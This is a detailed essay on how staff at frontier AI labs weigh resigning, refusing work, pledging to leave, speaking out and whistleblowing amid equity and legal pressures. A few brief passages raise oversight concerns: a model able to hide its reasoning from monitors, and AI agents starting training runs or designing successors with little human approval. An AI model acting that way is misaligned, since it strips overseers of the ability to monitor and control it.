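Research on government resignations offers some guidance, though it covers how often officials protest more than whether protest works. In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck examined 389 resignations by senior American officials in the twentieth century. Thirty-four, about 9%, protested publicly as they left. Most of the others left quietly, whatever they thought of the policies they had carried out.

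Resignations in protest have had mixed results. In early 2003, three American diplomats resigned over the planned invasion of Iraq, which went ahead that March. In October 1973, Attorney General Elliot Richardson and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, left office rather than obey President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The public was so angry that within days Nixon agreed to hand over tapes he had been withholding, and the House began to consider impeachment.

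Richardson and Ruckelshaus had refused a specific order that ordinary people could see was improper, and the courts and Congress had the power to act on it. The diplomats objected to a policy that Congress had already authorised. Coxon's situation was more like the diplomats', because he objected to something legal and no official had the power to make the labs stop. Two cases are far too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a resignation works better when it gives somebody with authority a definite decision to make. An AI researcher might come closest to this if she left over a particular model that regulators could block.

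### Joseph Rotblat

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, is often described as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up trying, he decided he no longer had a reason to stay and left at the end of the year.

Rotblat's departure had no effect on the bomb. The project could finish without him, and his colleagues couldn't learn from his example because he had agreed not to tell them why he was leaving. The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki eight months later. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalled that many scientists had stayed because they were curious whether their calculations were right. If he had been free to explain himself, some of them might at least have had to consider his reasons.

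Most of Rotblat's influence came from what he did afterwards. He moved into medical physics, campaigned against nuclear weapons and signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, in which leading scientists warned that nuclear war could end the human race. In 1957, he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk privately about disarmament. The first meeting had only 22 participants, but historians credit Pugwash with helping to make possible agreements such as the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Rotblat shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation.

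He might have done much of this if he had stayed at Los Alamos until the end of the war, as several other founders of the movement against nuclear weapons did. But he had left when his reason for building the bomb disappeared, which gave him unusual authority when he asked other scientists to examine their own work.

Former lab employees such as Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage have already founded their own organisations, but they may have much less time than Rotblat did. The first Pugwash conference took place more than 12 years after his resignation, and the test ban followed six years later. Many of the people now leaving AI labs expect superintelligence to arrive in far less time.

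## Staying and objecting

Most lab employees who fear superintelligence haven't resigned. They can still object, for example by speaking in public, refusing some work, organising with colleagues, or promising to leave if a particular thing happens. Each option suits some people much better than others.

### Speaking in public

An employee who speaks out can tell outsiders what people at the lab believe and keep her access to its next model. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks both spoke out after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Their most alarming remarks, on the chance of extinction and the lack of a reliable way to align models, got most of the attention, but the rest of what they wrote explains more about why they are still at the company.

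In a second post, which the journalist Jon Queally reproduced, Hubinger said the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic says is happening faster than it expected. The only explicit reason he gave for staying was his belief that the company was trying its best. But someone who thinks the danger lies mostly in later models can consistently believe that work on current ones is still useful.

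Marks wrote that developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they think they are racing against less responsible companies. "Insofar as there is a plan", he said, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training that they can align their successors better than people can align today's models. He does safety research at Anthropic because he hopes it will make extinction less likely.

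That plan needs a long series of successful handovers. If each generation of models had a 95% chance of aligning the next, the chance of ten successes in a row would be only about 60%. Marks can reasonably say that this is a reason to work on the handovers, but it gives a colleague little reason to make the next generation more capable.

Staying also weakens a public objection, because people ask why the speaker is still there. Newport found Hubinger's and Marks's posts more shocking than the resignation that prompted them, and he headlined his response as if Anthropic had threatened to kill billions of people. Neither man said in his posts what would make him leave. Saying so would have made their position easier to understand and given Anthropic something to worry about.

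Outsiders may also hear a milder version of what staff think. Large companies usually decide which employees can give interviews, and some ask to edit a podcast before it comes out. Joe Carlsmith, for example, showed *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* to Anthropic's communications staff before he published it, although he was speaking only for himself. Posting in a personal capacity, as Marks did, avoids some of this control.

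### Whether to call for a ban

A researcher can warn that AI could kill everyone without calling for the labs to stop. In 2025, two writers on an online forum argued that safety researchers who would prefer a ban to the current race should say so publicly. These researchers could keep their jobs, and could even say they would go on competing until everyone agreed to stop. Many Americans took a similar position during the Cold War, supporting arms control while their country was still building warheads. The writers also wanted outsiders to praise researchers who spoke up and to be suspicious of those who joined a lab and kept quiet.

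Their main reason was that nobody can coordinate on a halt without knowing that others want one. A politician who hears that experts see a risk of extinction may wonder whether they want to stop or just want more money for their projects. If the experts never mention stopping, the politician may conclude that they have things under control.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind disagreed. He thought a ban was politically hopeless for now, and that governments would probably carry it out badly even if they agreed to one. If he campaigned for a policy, he would choose one more likely to pass. He expected a public call for a ban either to go unnoticed or to annoy people at the company, whose leaders might start to see safety researchers as troublemakers. That would make it harder to persuade those leaders to use safer methods. He preferred to write internal memos and share frightening examples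 of model behaviour in the company's chat channels.

Others in the discussion worried that calling for a pause too early might use up the public's patience. They expected that in a few years researchers would have better evidence of misalignment, and AI systems that could help them make good use of a pause.

These are good reasons not to campaign for a ban, but weaker reasons for never mentioning that one would prefer it. Supporters of the proposal pointed out that a researcher can say in one sentence that a worldwide halt would be better than the race, then spend the rest of the interview on whistleblower protections or model testing. They added that a company that punished a researcher for saying this would be unlikely to listen to the same person in a crisis. The DeepMind researcher replied that large companies aren't that consistent. The people who approve interviews are trying to avoid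 bad headlines, and they have little to do with the people who decide how to train models.

He also said he would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, publicly asked for all the labs to be shut down. Nobody has shown him wrong about that, but within a year more than a thousand lab employees had signed a much milder request.

### The July letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, warns that AI capabilities could soon accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to control the pace of automated AI research.

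The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and Zvi credits its success to this in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. People could sign whether they wanted a slowdown immediately or only the option of one, and they didn't have to endorse any particular view of the danger. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented on the letter's website that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive. His colleague Dean Ball said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to plan for one.

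According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 people signed the letter on the first day. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324, including Ilya Sutskever. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and senior people at Google. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately respond, according to Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

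Support varied by company. Zvi reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on the first evening with LinkedIn's figures for each company's staff. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and DeepMind. These shares are far below a majority, though the share among researchers was probably higher, since the staff figures include salespeople and office managers.

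John Schulman, who signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said the letter helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. An engineer who privately wanted to slow down could now see that hundreds of colleagues might feel the same way and that her chief executive had signed too.

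But the executives' signatures also show how little the letter demanded. It asked the government for help and required nothing from the companies. Nolan reports that on 28 August, exactly a month after the letter came out, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra. This didn't break any promise. A letter that told the labs what to do in the meantime would have had far fewer signatures.

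### Refusing the work

An employee can sign a letter and still spend the rest of the day on the next training run, but conscientious refusal means declining to do that work. In September 2026, shortly after Coxon resigned, an argument circulated online that employees who were worried should stop doing harmful work and wait for the company to fire them. According to the argument, if the whole company was doing harm, they should refuse to work at all until it stopped its training runs.

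The argument is that a dismissal would hurt the company more than a resignation. Newspapers could report that a lab had fired somebody for refusing to make AI more dangerous. Leaders who describe themselves as thoughtful and sincere would have to explain the firing to their staff, many of whom joined because they believed that description. To avoid embarrassment, managers might negotiate, and other employees would learn that they could refuse too. Someone who resigns spares the company all of this and may be replaced by someone with fewer scruples.

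The most convincing reply is that a sensible company wouldn't fire an objector for objecting. It could move her to a harmless project, stop inviting her to meetings, and wait until she made a mistake that justified dismissing her. Outsiders would have trouble working out what had happened. When OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed erotica in ChatGPT, for example, she and the company disagreed about the reason. An employee who resigns can choose when to leave, how to explain it and which journalist to tell.

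Some rough numbers show when refusing is worth it. Count the public attention from a resignation as 1, suppose a dismissal for refusing would get 3, and let f be the chance that refusing leads to dismissal. Someone who refuses and then does nothing else gets 3f on average, which is better than resigning only if f is above one third. But an employee whose company doesn't fire her can still resign later. She would then get

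3f + (1 − f) = 1 + 2f,

which is always more than 1. If the company has spent the intervening months making her look difficult, however, her resignation might attract only half as much attention. The average would fall to 0.5 + 2.5f, and refusing first would be better only if the chance of dismissal were above 20%. An employee with a strong reputation and recent good reviews can therefore afford to refuse first. Someone whose manager is already unhappy with her probably can't.

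Refusal is also harder for outsiders to verify than resignation, because they can't easily tell whether someone who stayed has stopped doing harmful work or only says she has. It's often unclear which work is harmful, since safety experiments and capabilities runs can depend on the same software. The problem is worse for a safety researcher, because her employer can say that she is refusing to do safety work.

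Refusal works best when the task is specific. An engineer could decline to launch a particular pretraining run, or to build a system that lets AI agents start training runs without human approval. A lobbyist could decline to argue against independent audits. Each could explain the refusal in an email, making it harder for the company to give a different account later.

It also helps to refuse as a group. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that nine Google engineers had refused to build an air gap, a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts. Google postponed the feature. A manager can reassign one engineer's task, but nine people in the same specialised group are much harder to replace.

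Maurice Chiodo, who teaches ethics to mathematicians at Cambridge, suggests in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) that a team agree in advance on what it will and won't work on, and that if one member objects to a task, nobody else will do it either. He also advises people to save money and be ready to change jobs, since it is too late to start once the employer has made its request. He thinks a refusal can succeed even if somebody else later does the work. Replacements have to learn a complicated system, perhaps without help from the people who built it, and the delay may be long enough for circumstances to change. At a frontier lab, a delay of a few months can take up most of the time between one model and the next.

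### Strikes and unions

In a strike, many employees refuse to work at once, which puts pressure on a company without permanently removing the people who object. In November 2018, about 20,000 Google employees walked out for part of a day over the company's handling of sexual harassment. A week later, Google stopped forcing employees to take harassment claims to private arbitration.

Nobody has organised a comparable walkout over superintelligence. A strike would slow research almost immediately, because AI agents still spend much of their time waiting for people. This effect may shrink as agents learn to run projects by themselves, so anyone considering a strike has a reason to do it sooner.

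American law generally protects employees who strike together over pay or working conditions, but it's less clear that it protects a strike over what the company should build. A lawyer could try arguing that the risk of being killed by the product is a working condition. The law also excludes supervisors, and it usually doesn't protect a partial strike, in which people stay at work and draw their pay but refuse some of their tasks. A team that followed Chiodo's advice could therefore have less legal protection than one that walked out, so its members would have good reason to talk to a labour lawyer first.

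A union could give staff legal advice, money during a dispute and a negotiator. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that about 300 DeepMind employees in London were trying to unionise, partly because they objected to military work. Some people concerned about extinction have proposed unions at the other labs, arguing that a company would then have to answer to someone besides its shareholders, even if most union members cared mainly about pay.

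A union's members might not support a pause, because many employees own shares in the company and a pause could make those shares worth much less. If the union held a vote on stopping the next training run, its members could easily vote to continue, and managers could then say that even the workforce opposed a pause.

### Two times staff got their way

In 2018, Google employees persuaded the company not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 4,000 eventually signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. Google told staff of its decision in June, and a few days later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

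The employees changed what Google did for almost seven years, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir. In February 2025, Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles, and by the following year it had signed the contract that led Alex Turner to resign after his own petition failed.

Maven was also cheap to give up. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million at first, when Google's revenue was over $100 billion a year. Executives hoped for much larger military contracts later, but these would still have been a small part of the business. Frontier models are nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business, so employees who ask either company to stop building them are asking it to give up far more.

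OpenAI's staff had far more power in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave for Microsoft over Sam Altman's dismissal. Their letter, which most signed within three days, demanded that the directors reinstate him and then resign. Altman returned that week, and most of the old board left.

The staff's threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had publicly offered all of them jobs. They had a single demand and almost all of them supported it, so the board would have been left with almost no employees. They also had a financial interest in the outcome, since they were about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended the sale. Business Insider later reported that many of them had never wanted to work at Microsoft and that some had felt pressure to sign the letter. The board gave in without finding out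 how many would have left.

The directors said they had removed Altman because he was not consistently candid with them, and the staff overruled them. The episode was not about making AI safer, but it shows that a lab's employees can change who runs it in less than a week if nearly all of them want to.

A threat to quit over superintelligence would lack most of these advantages. The staff disagree about the danger and would lose money if the company stopped. Moving to a rival would defeat the purpose, so they would need other jobs to go to. But they might not need 90% of the company to join them. If only 60 people know how to run a lab's largest training runs, 30 of them could delay the next one, which hundreds of other employees might be unable to do.

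### Promising to leave later

A researcher who would leave with 30 colleagues may not want to leave alone, because she would give up her job and the lab might barely notice. If all of them think this way, none of them will leave.

A conditional pledge can spare researchers from having to go first, because each person promises to leave only if enough others promise the same. Suppose that in a lab of 200 researchers, five would leave whatever the others did, 25 more would leave if at least 30 people were going in total, and another 40 would leave if at least 60 were. Without a pledge, the first five leave and everyone else stays, because five is short of 30. But if they all give their conditions to a trusted outsider, she can add them up. The first two groups make 30, which satisfies the second group, and all three make 70, which satisfies the third. She can then tell all 70 that their conditions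 have been met. If too few people sign, she destroys the list without their managers seeing it.

No frontier lab's staff are known to have set up anything like this, but at least one person has described the reasoning. In the 2025 discussion about public statements, a capabilities researcher at Anthropic called the industry's approach incredibly reckless and supported a global moratorium. The researcher would probably have quit if large fractions of other labs' staff had felt the same way, but didn't believe enough of them did. With a list held by an outsider, the researcher could have checked whether that was true.

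There are better examples outside AI. In 2007, nearly 13,000 Finnish nurses signed resignations that would take effect on 19 November unless they got a large pay rise. Parliament passed an emergency law to make some of them work, but on 19 November their union and the employers agreed on rises of more than 20% over four years. The nurses had a precise demand and a deadline, and hospitals couldn't run without them.

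The Free State Project is a less encouraging case. Its members promised to move to New Hampshire to make the state more libertarian once 20,000 people had signed up. They reached that number in 2016 and had five years to move, but most didn't. People readily sign a pledge when its condition seems remote. Lab employees could make their promises harder to break by signing resignation letters in advance, as the nurses did, and by also promising not to join another frontier lab.

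In the mid-1980s, about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers pledged unconditionally not to take money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. They included more than half of the professors in the top 20 American physics departments. The programme still had far more applicants than it could fund. The pledge probably did more to persuade Congress and the public that physicists doubted the shield would work than to slow the research.

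A researcher can also pledge to leave if a particular event occurs. For example, her lab might start training a model after outside evaluators have warned against it, or AI systems might lead more than half of its research before any law limits them. At Anthropic, that share had already reached 26% by August 2026, so someone who had chosen that threshold could see it approaching. Writing the condition down beforehand makes it harder to loosen when the time comes.

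A promise to stop or quit is weaker when whoever made it also decides whether its conditions have been met. OpenAI's 2018 charter promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. It gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of a trigger. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and it has never announced that one was. An employee who promises to leave "if things get reckless" has the same problem. She would do better to let friends outside the industry decide whether the lab has become reckless.

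Even a well-designed pledge can deprive a lab of the opposition that Albert Hirschman thought an organisation needs, because the people who sign are likely to be the most worried and may all leave together. A pledge is therefore most useful if the company knows about it and changes course to keep the signatories. This is a reason to tell managers how many people have signed and what would make them leave, while keeping the names secret.

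### Which option suits whom

A well-known safety researcher has the most to gain from speaking out. Journalists will quote her, her employer would look bad if it punished her, and she can continue work that may be protecting people. She should say what she wants governments to do and what would make her leave. If her company won't let her, that is some evidence that she has little influence there.

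An unknown pretraining engineer is in almost the opposite position. Few people would read his post if he stayed, and his ordinary work brings superintelligence closer. If he is one of a handful of people who understand a critical system, an open refusal could cause a real delay, especially if the others join him. If he is one of hundreds, a joint pledge would probably do more. If both fail, resigning publicly may be his only way to get attention, and Coxon's case shows that it can work for someone unknown.

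People who test models or write safety reports can object clearly by refusing to approve a report they think is misleading. A manager then has to overrule them, preferably in writing. Policy staff can similarly refuse to lobby against a law they support. They can all do this without deciding whether the whole company is harmful, because they only need to judge whether they can honestly put their names to a particular document.

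Junior employees with little money saved and no special skills have the least leverage, and it would be unfair to expect them to risk much. They can sign letters, join a union if there is one, and sign a pledge that takes effect only if many others sign it too.

Executives have less excuse for objecting without acting. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the July letter, and Axios quotes him as saying that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. His role makes that statement more informative than anything a junior researcher could say, but he also helps set the training schedule, while a junior researcher can only ask for a slower one.

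## The pressures on people inside the labs

Anyone at a frontier lab who refuses a task, speaks out or leaves may lose a lot of money. Anthropic and OpenAI pay their staff partly in shares, which have risen so fast that a researcher who resigns at the wrong moment can give up millions of dollars. She may also have signed a contract that limits what she can say, and most of the people she talks to every day have decided to stay.

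### What leaving costs

A company usually promises shares when it hires someone and hands them over gradually, a process called vesting. An employee who leaves keeps the vested shares and loses the rest. Suppose a lab promises an engineer 48,000 shares over four years, at 1,000 a month, but gives her none until she has worked there for six months. If she leaves after two years, she keeps 24,000 shares and gives up the other 24,000. Leaving costs her $480,000 if the shares are worth $20 each, and nearly $2 million if the price has risen to $83.

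Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so she may be a millionaire on paper and still unable to buy a flat. A coming share offering gives her a date after which she can start selling her shares. Until then, she has a good reason not to frighten investors, because a lower share price would hurt her and most of her friends at work.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with no equity, because staff must stay six months before any shares vest, according to Axios. The equity Zvi says Coxon has pledged to donate is therefore almost certainly in OpenAI. Coxon said the money he gave up at Anthropic barely affected his decision, according to The Free Press Journal.

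Until recently, he couldn't have donated the OpenAI shares. *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* (Field, 2025) reports that current and former staff had complained for years about this restriction. OpenAI relented in November 2025, but only for shares it considered eligible. A private company can restrict what people do with their shares long after they leave.

### Anthropic goes public

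Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company had priced them at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and they closed that day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The offering and private sales to companies such as Google and Nvidia raised more than $107 billion, a record. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion.

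Hill.com, which tracks shares in private companies, estimated that 5,100 of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held equity worth more than $1 million, and that about 600 held more than $100 million. This wealth is on paper, and nobody outside the company can check the estimates. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* also reports that Andrew Benson told CNN that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they could lose by leaving. Low turnover could equally mean that people like working there or believe in their work, but it would be surprising if the money had no effect.

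Staff can't sell all their shares at once. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, they could sell 10% on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results, early next year. After that, most will have to set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many will have to wait 60 days before the sale goes through. Walter, Kurschat and Stephan (2026) add in *Anthropic-IPO* that the founders and the biggest shareholders face restrictions of up to a year.

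Under these rules, an employee who decides to resign in protest can't quickly sell her shares before denouncing the company, so she will probably still own a large stake when she speaks. On the other hand, the rules could put employees in a better position to object by making them better informed. A wealth adviser quoted by Mint thinks executives will be able to share more sensitive information with staff, because staff won't be able to trade on it quickly.

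Palazzolo raised the opposite possibility in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To an Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, published on the day of the listing. Someone with $10 million in vested shares could sell a tenth of them on the first day and live on the proceeds for years, so she no longer has to stay for fear of losing her income. A colleague who joined this spring still has nearly all his shares to earn. The listing may therefore make it easier for the longest-serving employees to leave and harder for the newest. It is too soon to see either effect in the numbers.

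### Giving the money away

Many of Anthropic's early employees came from effective altruism and plan to donate much of their wealth, which the company encourages. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, people hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares, and the company will give three more for each one. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, matched one for one. For someone with $10 million in vested shares, the maximum pledge would therefore direct $20 million to charity under the early terms and $5 million under the later ones.

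An employee who gives away half her fortune is less greedy than one who keeps it all, but she isn't necessarily freer to leave. If she would have pledged half of her next $1 million in shares, and the match still applied, resigning would cost her $500,000 and her charities $2 million, so she could easily feel that quitting was selfish. A pause that halved Anthropic's value would also cost the charities money.

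The sums are large enough to affect the company's critics. Anthropic says about a fifth of its stock will go to public benefit, counting pledges by founders and staff and a proposed new fund, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026). That stock would be worth around $300 billion at the offer price. If even 1% of it reached organisations working on AI safety, many of the people meant to hold Anthropic to account would depend on its share price.

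Fore (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Dario Amodei has reportedly worried about AI workers putting money ahead of the mission, and that Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. That question may screen out a few people who care only about money, but it doesn't test what a sincere person will do when the stock goes up.

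The company's leaders have financial pressures of their own. Walter and colleagues report that Anthropic has promised to pay about $901 billion over the coming years, almost all of it for computing power, with $452 billion due by the end of 2030. Before the offering, it had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. With the new money, it could make those payments for a little over two years without any income, ignoring wages and other costs. It could therefore afford to pause for a few months, particularly since customers would keep paying for existing models, but a halt lasting many years would be much harder to afford.

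### The papers OpenAI asked people to sign

Vesting makes it expensive to leave. In 2024, journalists discovered that OpenAI had also been giving departing employees an agreement that forbade them from ever criticising the company or even revealing that the agreement existed. If they didn't sign, they could lose equity that had already vested.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement when he left that April. He expected to lose the equity he had earned, which The New York Times put at roughly $1.7 million. He said it was the vast majority of his net worth. Because he refused, he could also say publicly that he had turned the agreement down. People who had signed couldn't discuss it, and their silence had looked to outsiders like contentment.

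Vox published the story on 17 May 2024, the same week that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. Sam Altman responded the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision, which he said he hadn't known about. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and his signature. He may not have read them closely, but the company had been using the threat in his name. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the agreements and wouldn't cancel their vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his.

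The threat had worked well while it was secret, but OpenAI could not defend it publicly and abandoned it within days of its exposure, without an order from a court or regulator. Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In July 2024, one of its co-founders acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and said people who had signed them were free to say so and to raise safety concerns.

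That month, whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements had discouraged staff from reporting wrongdoing to the government. Federal rules forbid this, even at privately held companies.

### A right to warn

On 4 June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, said that several current OpenAI employees had endorsed it anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024). OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

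The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. They wouldn't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by interfering with their vested equity.
2. They would set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to report risks to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let current and former staff discuss risks publicly, provided they protected trade secrets.
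4. They wouldn't retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other ways of reporting it had failed.

The last principle is the most demanding because a company that accepted it would let employees decide that the official process had failed and then reveal things the company wanted to keep secret. An employee could misjudge the danger or publish details that helped a rival or a criminal. But without this principle, a company could satisfy the other three and still ignore a serious warning sent through the anonymous channel.

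The signatories said that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but that many of the risks they feared came from legal activities. American employers can generally fire people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so an employee who reveals something dangerous but legal may have no protection.

### What the law protects now

California partly filled this gap with SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who warn the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. This means, roughly, a risk that a model could help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The danger doesn't have to involve breaking a law. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send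 monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

However, this part of the law leaves out most of the staff, because it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It probably wouldn't have covered Coxon, who spent nearly all his career on pretraining. It also doesn't protect anyone who goes to a newspaper or posts on X.

European law covers more people. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected those who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former employees. They can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or immediately if the danger is imminent. But they must at least reasonably believe that they are reporting a breach. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so reckless conduct may well count as a breach. It is less clear how much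 the directive helps somebody who works in San Francisco.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect contractors as well as employees who report that a company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company broke no law. Like the Sanders bill, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

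| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | Can they go public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for serious safety risks | Specific catastrophic dangers, or breaches of SB 53 | Not protected |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | Yes, in some circumstances |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Employees and contractors | Substantial, specific dangers, or breaches of federal law | Not protected |

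Suppose a lab decides to let its best internal model design the next one, with people reviewing only a small sample of the work. The company's published safety policy allows this, and no American law forbids it. SB 53 protects a member of the safety team in California who tells the attorney general how this might lead to a disaster, but a pretraining engineer with the same evidence can't rely on that law. If either of them tells a reporter, the company may be able to fire them and sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

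British law is more generous in that it can protect a worker who reports that somebody's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if the employer is obeying the law. That may help staff at DeepMind's headquarters in London.

None of these laws was written for Coxon's main complaint, that the whole race was a reckless gamble. That is a view about an industry rather than a specific danger or breach, so an attorney general who received it in a confidential report would have little to investigate. Anthropic's listing gives its employees another protection, because American law shields employees of public companies who report that investors have been misled. If a lab told shareholders that it had a model under control but its own tests showed otherwise, an employee could report this to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

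### How people change their minds without noticing

Legal protection is useful only to people who still think something is wrong. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US thinks working at a lab can change their minds, because high pay, status and admired colleagues gradually make the company's plans seem more reasonable. In her view, employees believe they have learned more about the subject, not that they have given in to pressure.

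Experiments support the general idea. In the 1990s, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave people the same file on a motorcycle accident and asked some to represent the injured rider and others the driver. They offered a bonus for correctly predicting how much a judge had awarded. The people representing the rider still predicted about $14,500 more on average. The gap shrank a lot when people learned which side they were on only after reading the file, so having a stake had affected how they read the evidence.

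Elmore's argument also draws on how influence works in groups. A worried researcher may join a lab hoping to change her colleagues' minds, but they far outnumber her. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 40%, each of her 20 colleagues puts it at 10%, and every week each person moves 1% of the way towards the average view of the others. After a year, her estimate has fallen to about 28%, and theirs has risen to 10.6%. Her colleagues have moved 12 points in total, as much as she has, but that is only 0.6 points each, which nobody would notice. She might not notice her own change either, since it never exceeds 0.3 points in a week.

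That doesn't show that she has become less accurate, because her colleagues have seen the models up close and may be right. At Anthropic, many of them already fear extinction, so conformity could keep her afraid but might weaken her belief that people who fear extinction shouldn't build the thing they fear. Coxon's description of Anthropic, where people took the danger seriously and kept going, fits this better than the idea that conformity makes people less afraid.

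*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) applies the older idea of ethical fading, in which people focus so much on deadlines or growth that they stop seeing the moral side of a decision, to Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong argues that competition can weaken ethics and safety reviews even when the review teams still exist, because the teams have less time and nobody has to follow their advice. The paper relies on public documents and press reports, which are better evidence of what happened to the teams than of what individual employees stopped noticing.

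One proposed safeguard is for a researcher to write down, before taking the job, which warning signs would make her seriously reconsider it and a few firmer limits at which she promises to leave. The lawsuit experiment suggests that the timing matters, because she judges the evidence before she has a stake in the answer. Other precautions are to keep close friends outside the industry and to live on far less than the lab pays. Somebody who takes home $300,000 a year and spends $100,000 saves enough each year to live for two years without work.

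The list can fail if she chooses limits so extreme that only a disaster would cross them, or if she decides when the time comes that this case is different. She may be right that it is different, since nobody writing a list in 2023 could have foreseen every situation in 2026. It therefore helps to write down the reasoning as well as the limit. For example, she might have planned to leave once a model could hide its reasoning, because nobody would then be able to monitor it. A new way of monitoring models would be a legitimate reason to stay, but a larger share grant would not.

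People who defend lab work reply that outsiders face social pressure too. A campaigner's friends, reputation and salary may all depend on her believing that the labs are reckless, so it would be awkward for her to conclude that Anthropic was doing more good than harm. One critic of Elmore's appeal complained that it was overstated and tried to push people towards a conclusion rather than help them reach their own.

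This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that outsiders are neutral, but it doesn't make the two groups equally biased. Few campaigners would lose $10 million by changing their minds, but a small movement held together by a shared moral belief may punish dissent more harshly than a company with thousands of employees. Neither side can settle the question by pointing out the other's motives, so it makes sense to give extra weight to people who speak against their own interests, as Coxon did when he left and as a PauseAI organiser would by publicly defending a lab.

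### Protests, hunger strikes and threats

Some campaigners try to pressure staff directly. In early September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop racing towards superintelligence. He continued for about a month. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held a similar strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi stopped after about a week on medical advice, and Sheremet continued for roughly another week.

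Trazzi's demand was fairly modest. He wanted Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading labs agreed to do the same. Hassabis didn't say so during the strike. At Davos the following January, he told an interviewer that he would probably support a pause if every other company and country joined in. The strike may have made him think about the question, but he had talked about international cooperation for years, and there is no good evidence that the strike changed his mind.

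Protesters also gathered outside Anthropic's Nasdaq listing, calling for a freeze on AI as Dario and Daniela Amodei rang the opening bell (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). An employee who became a multimillionaire that morning was unlikely to listen to them.

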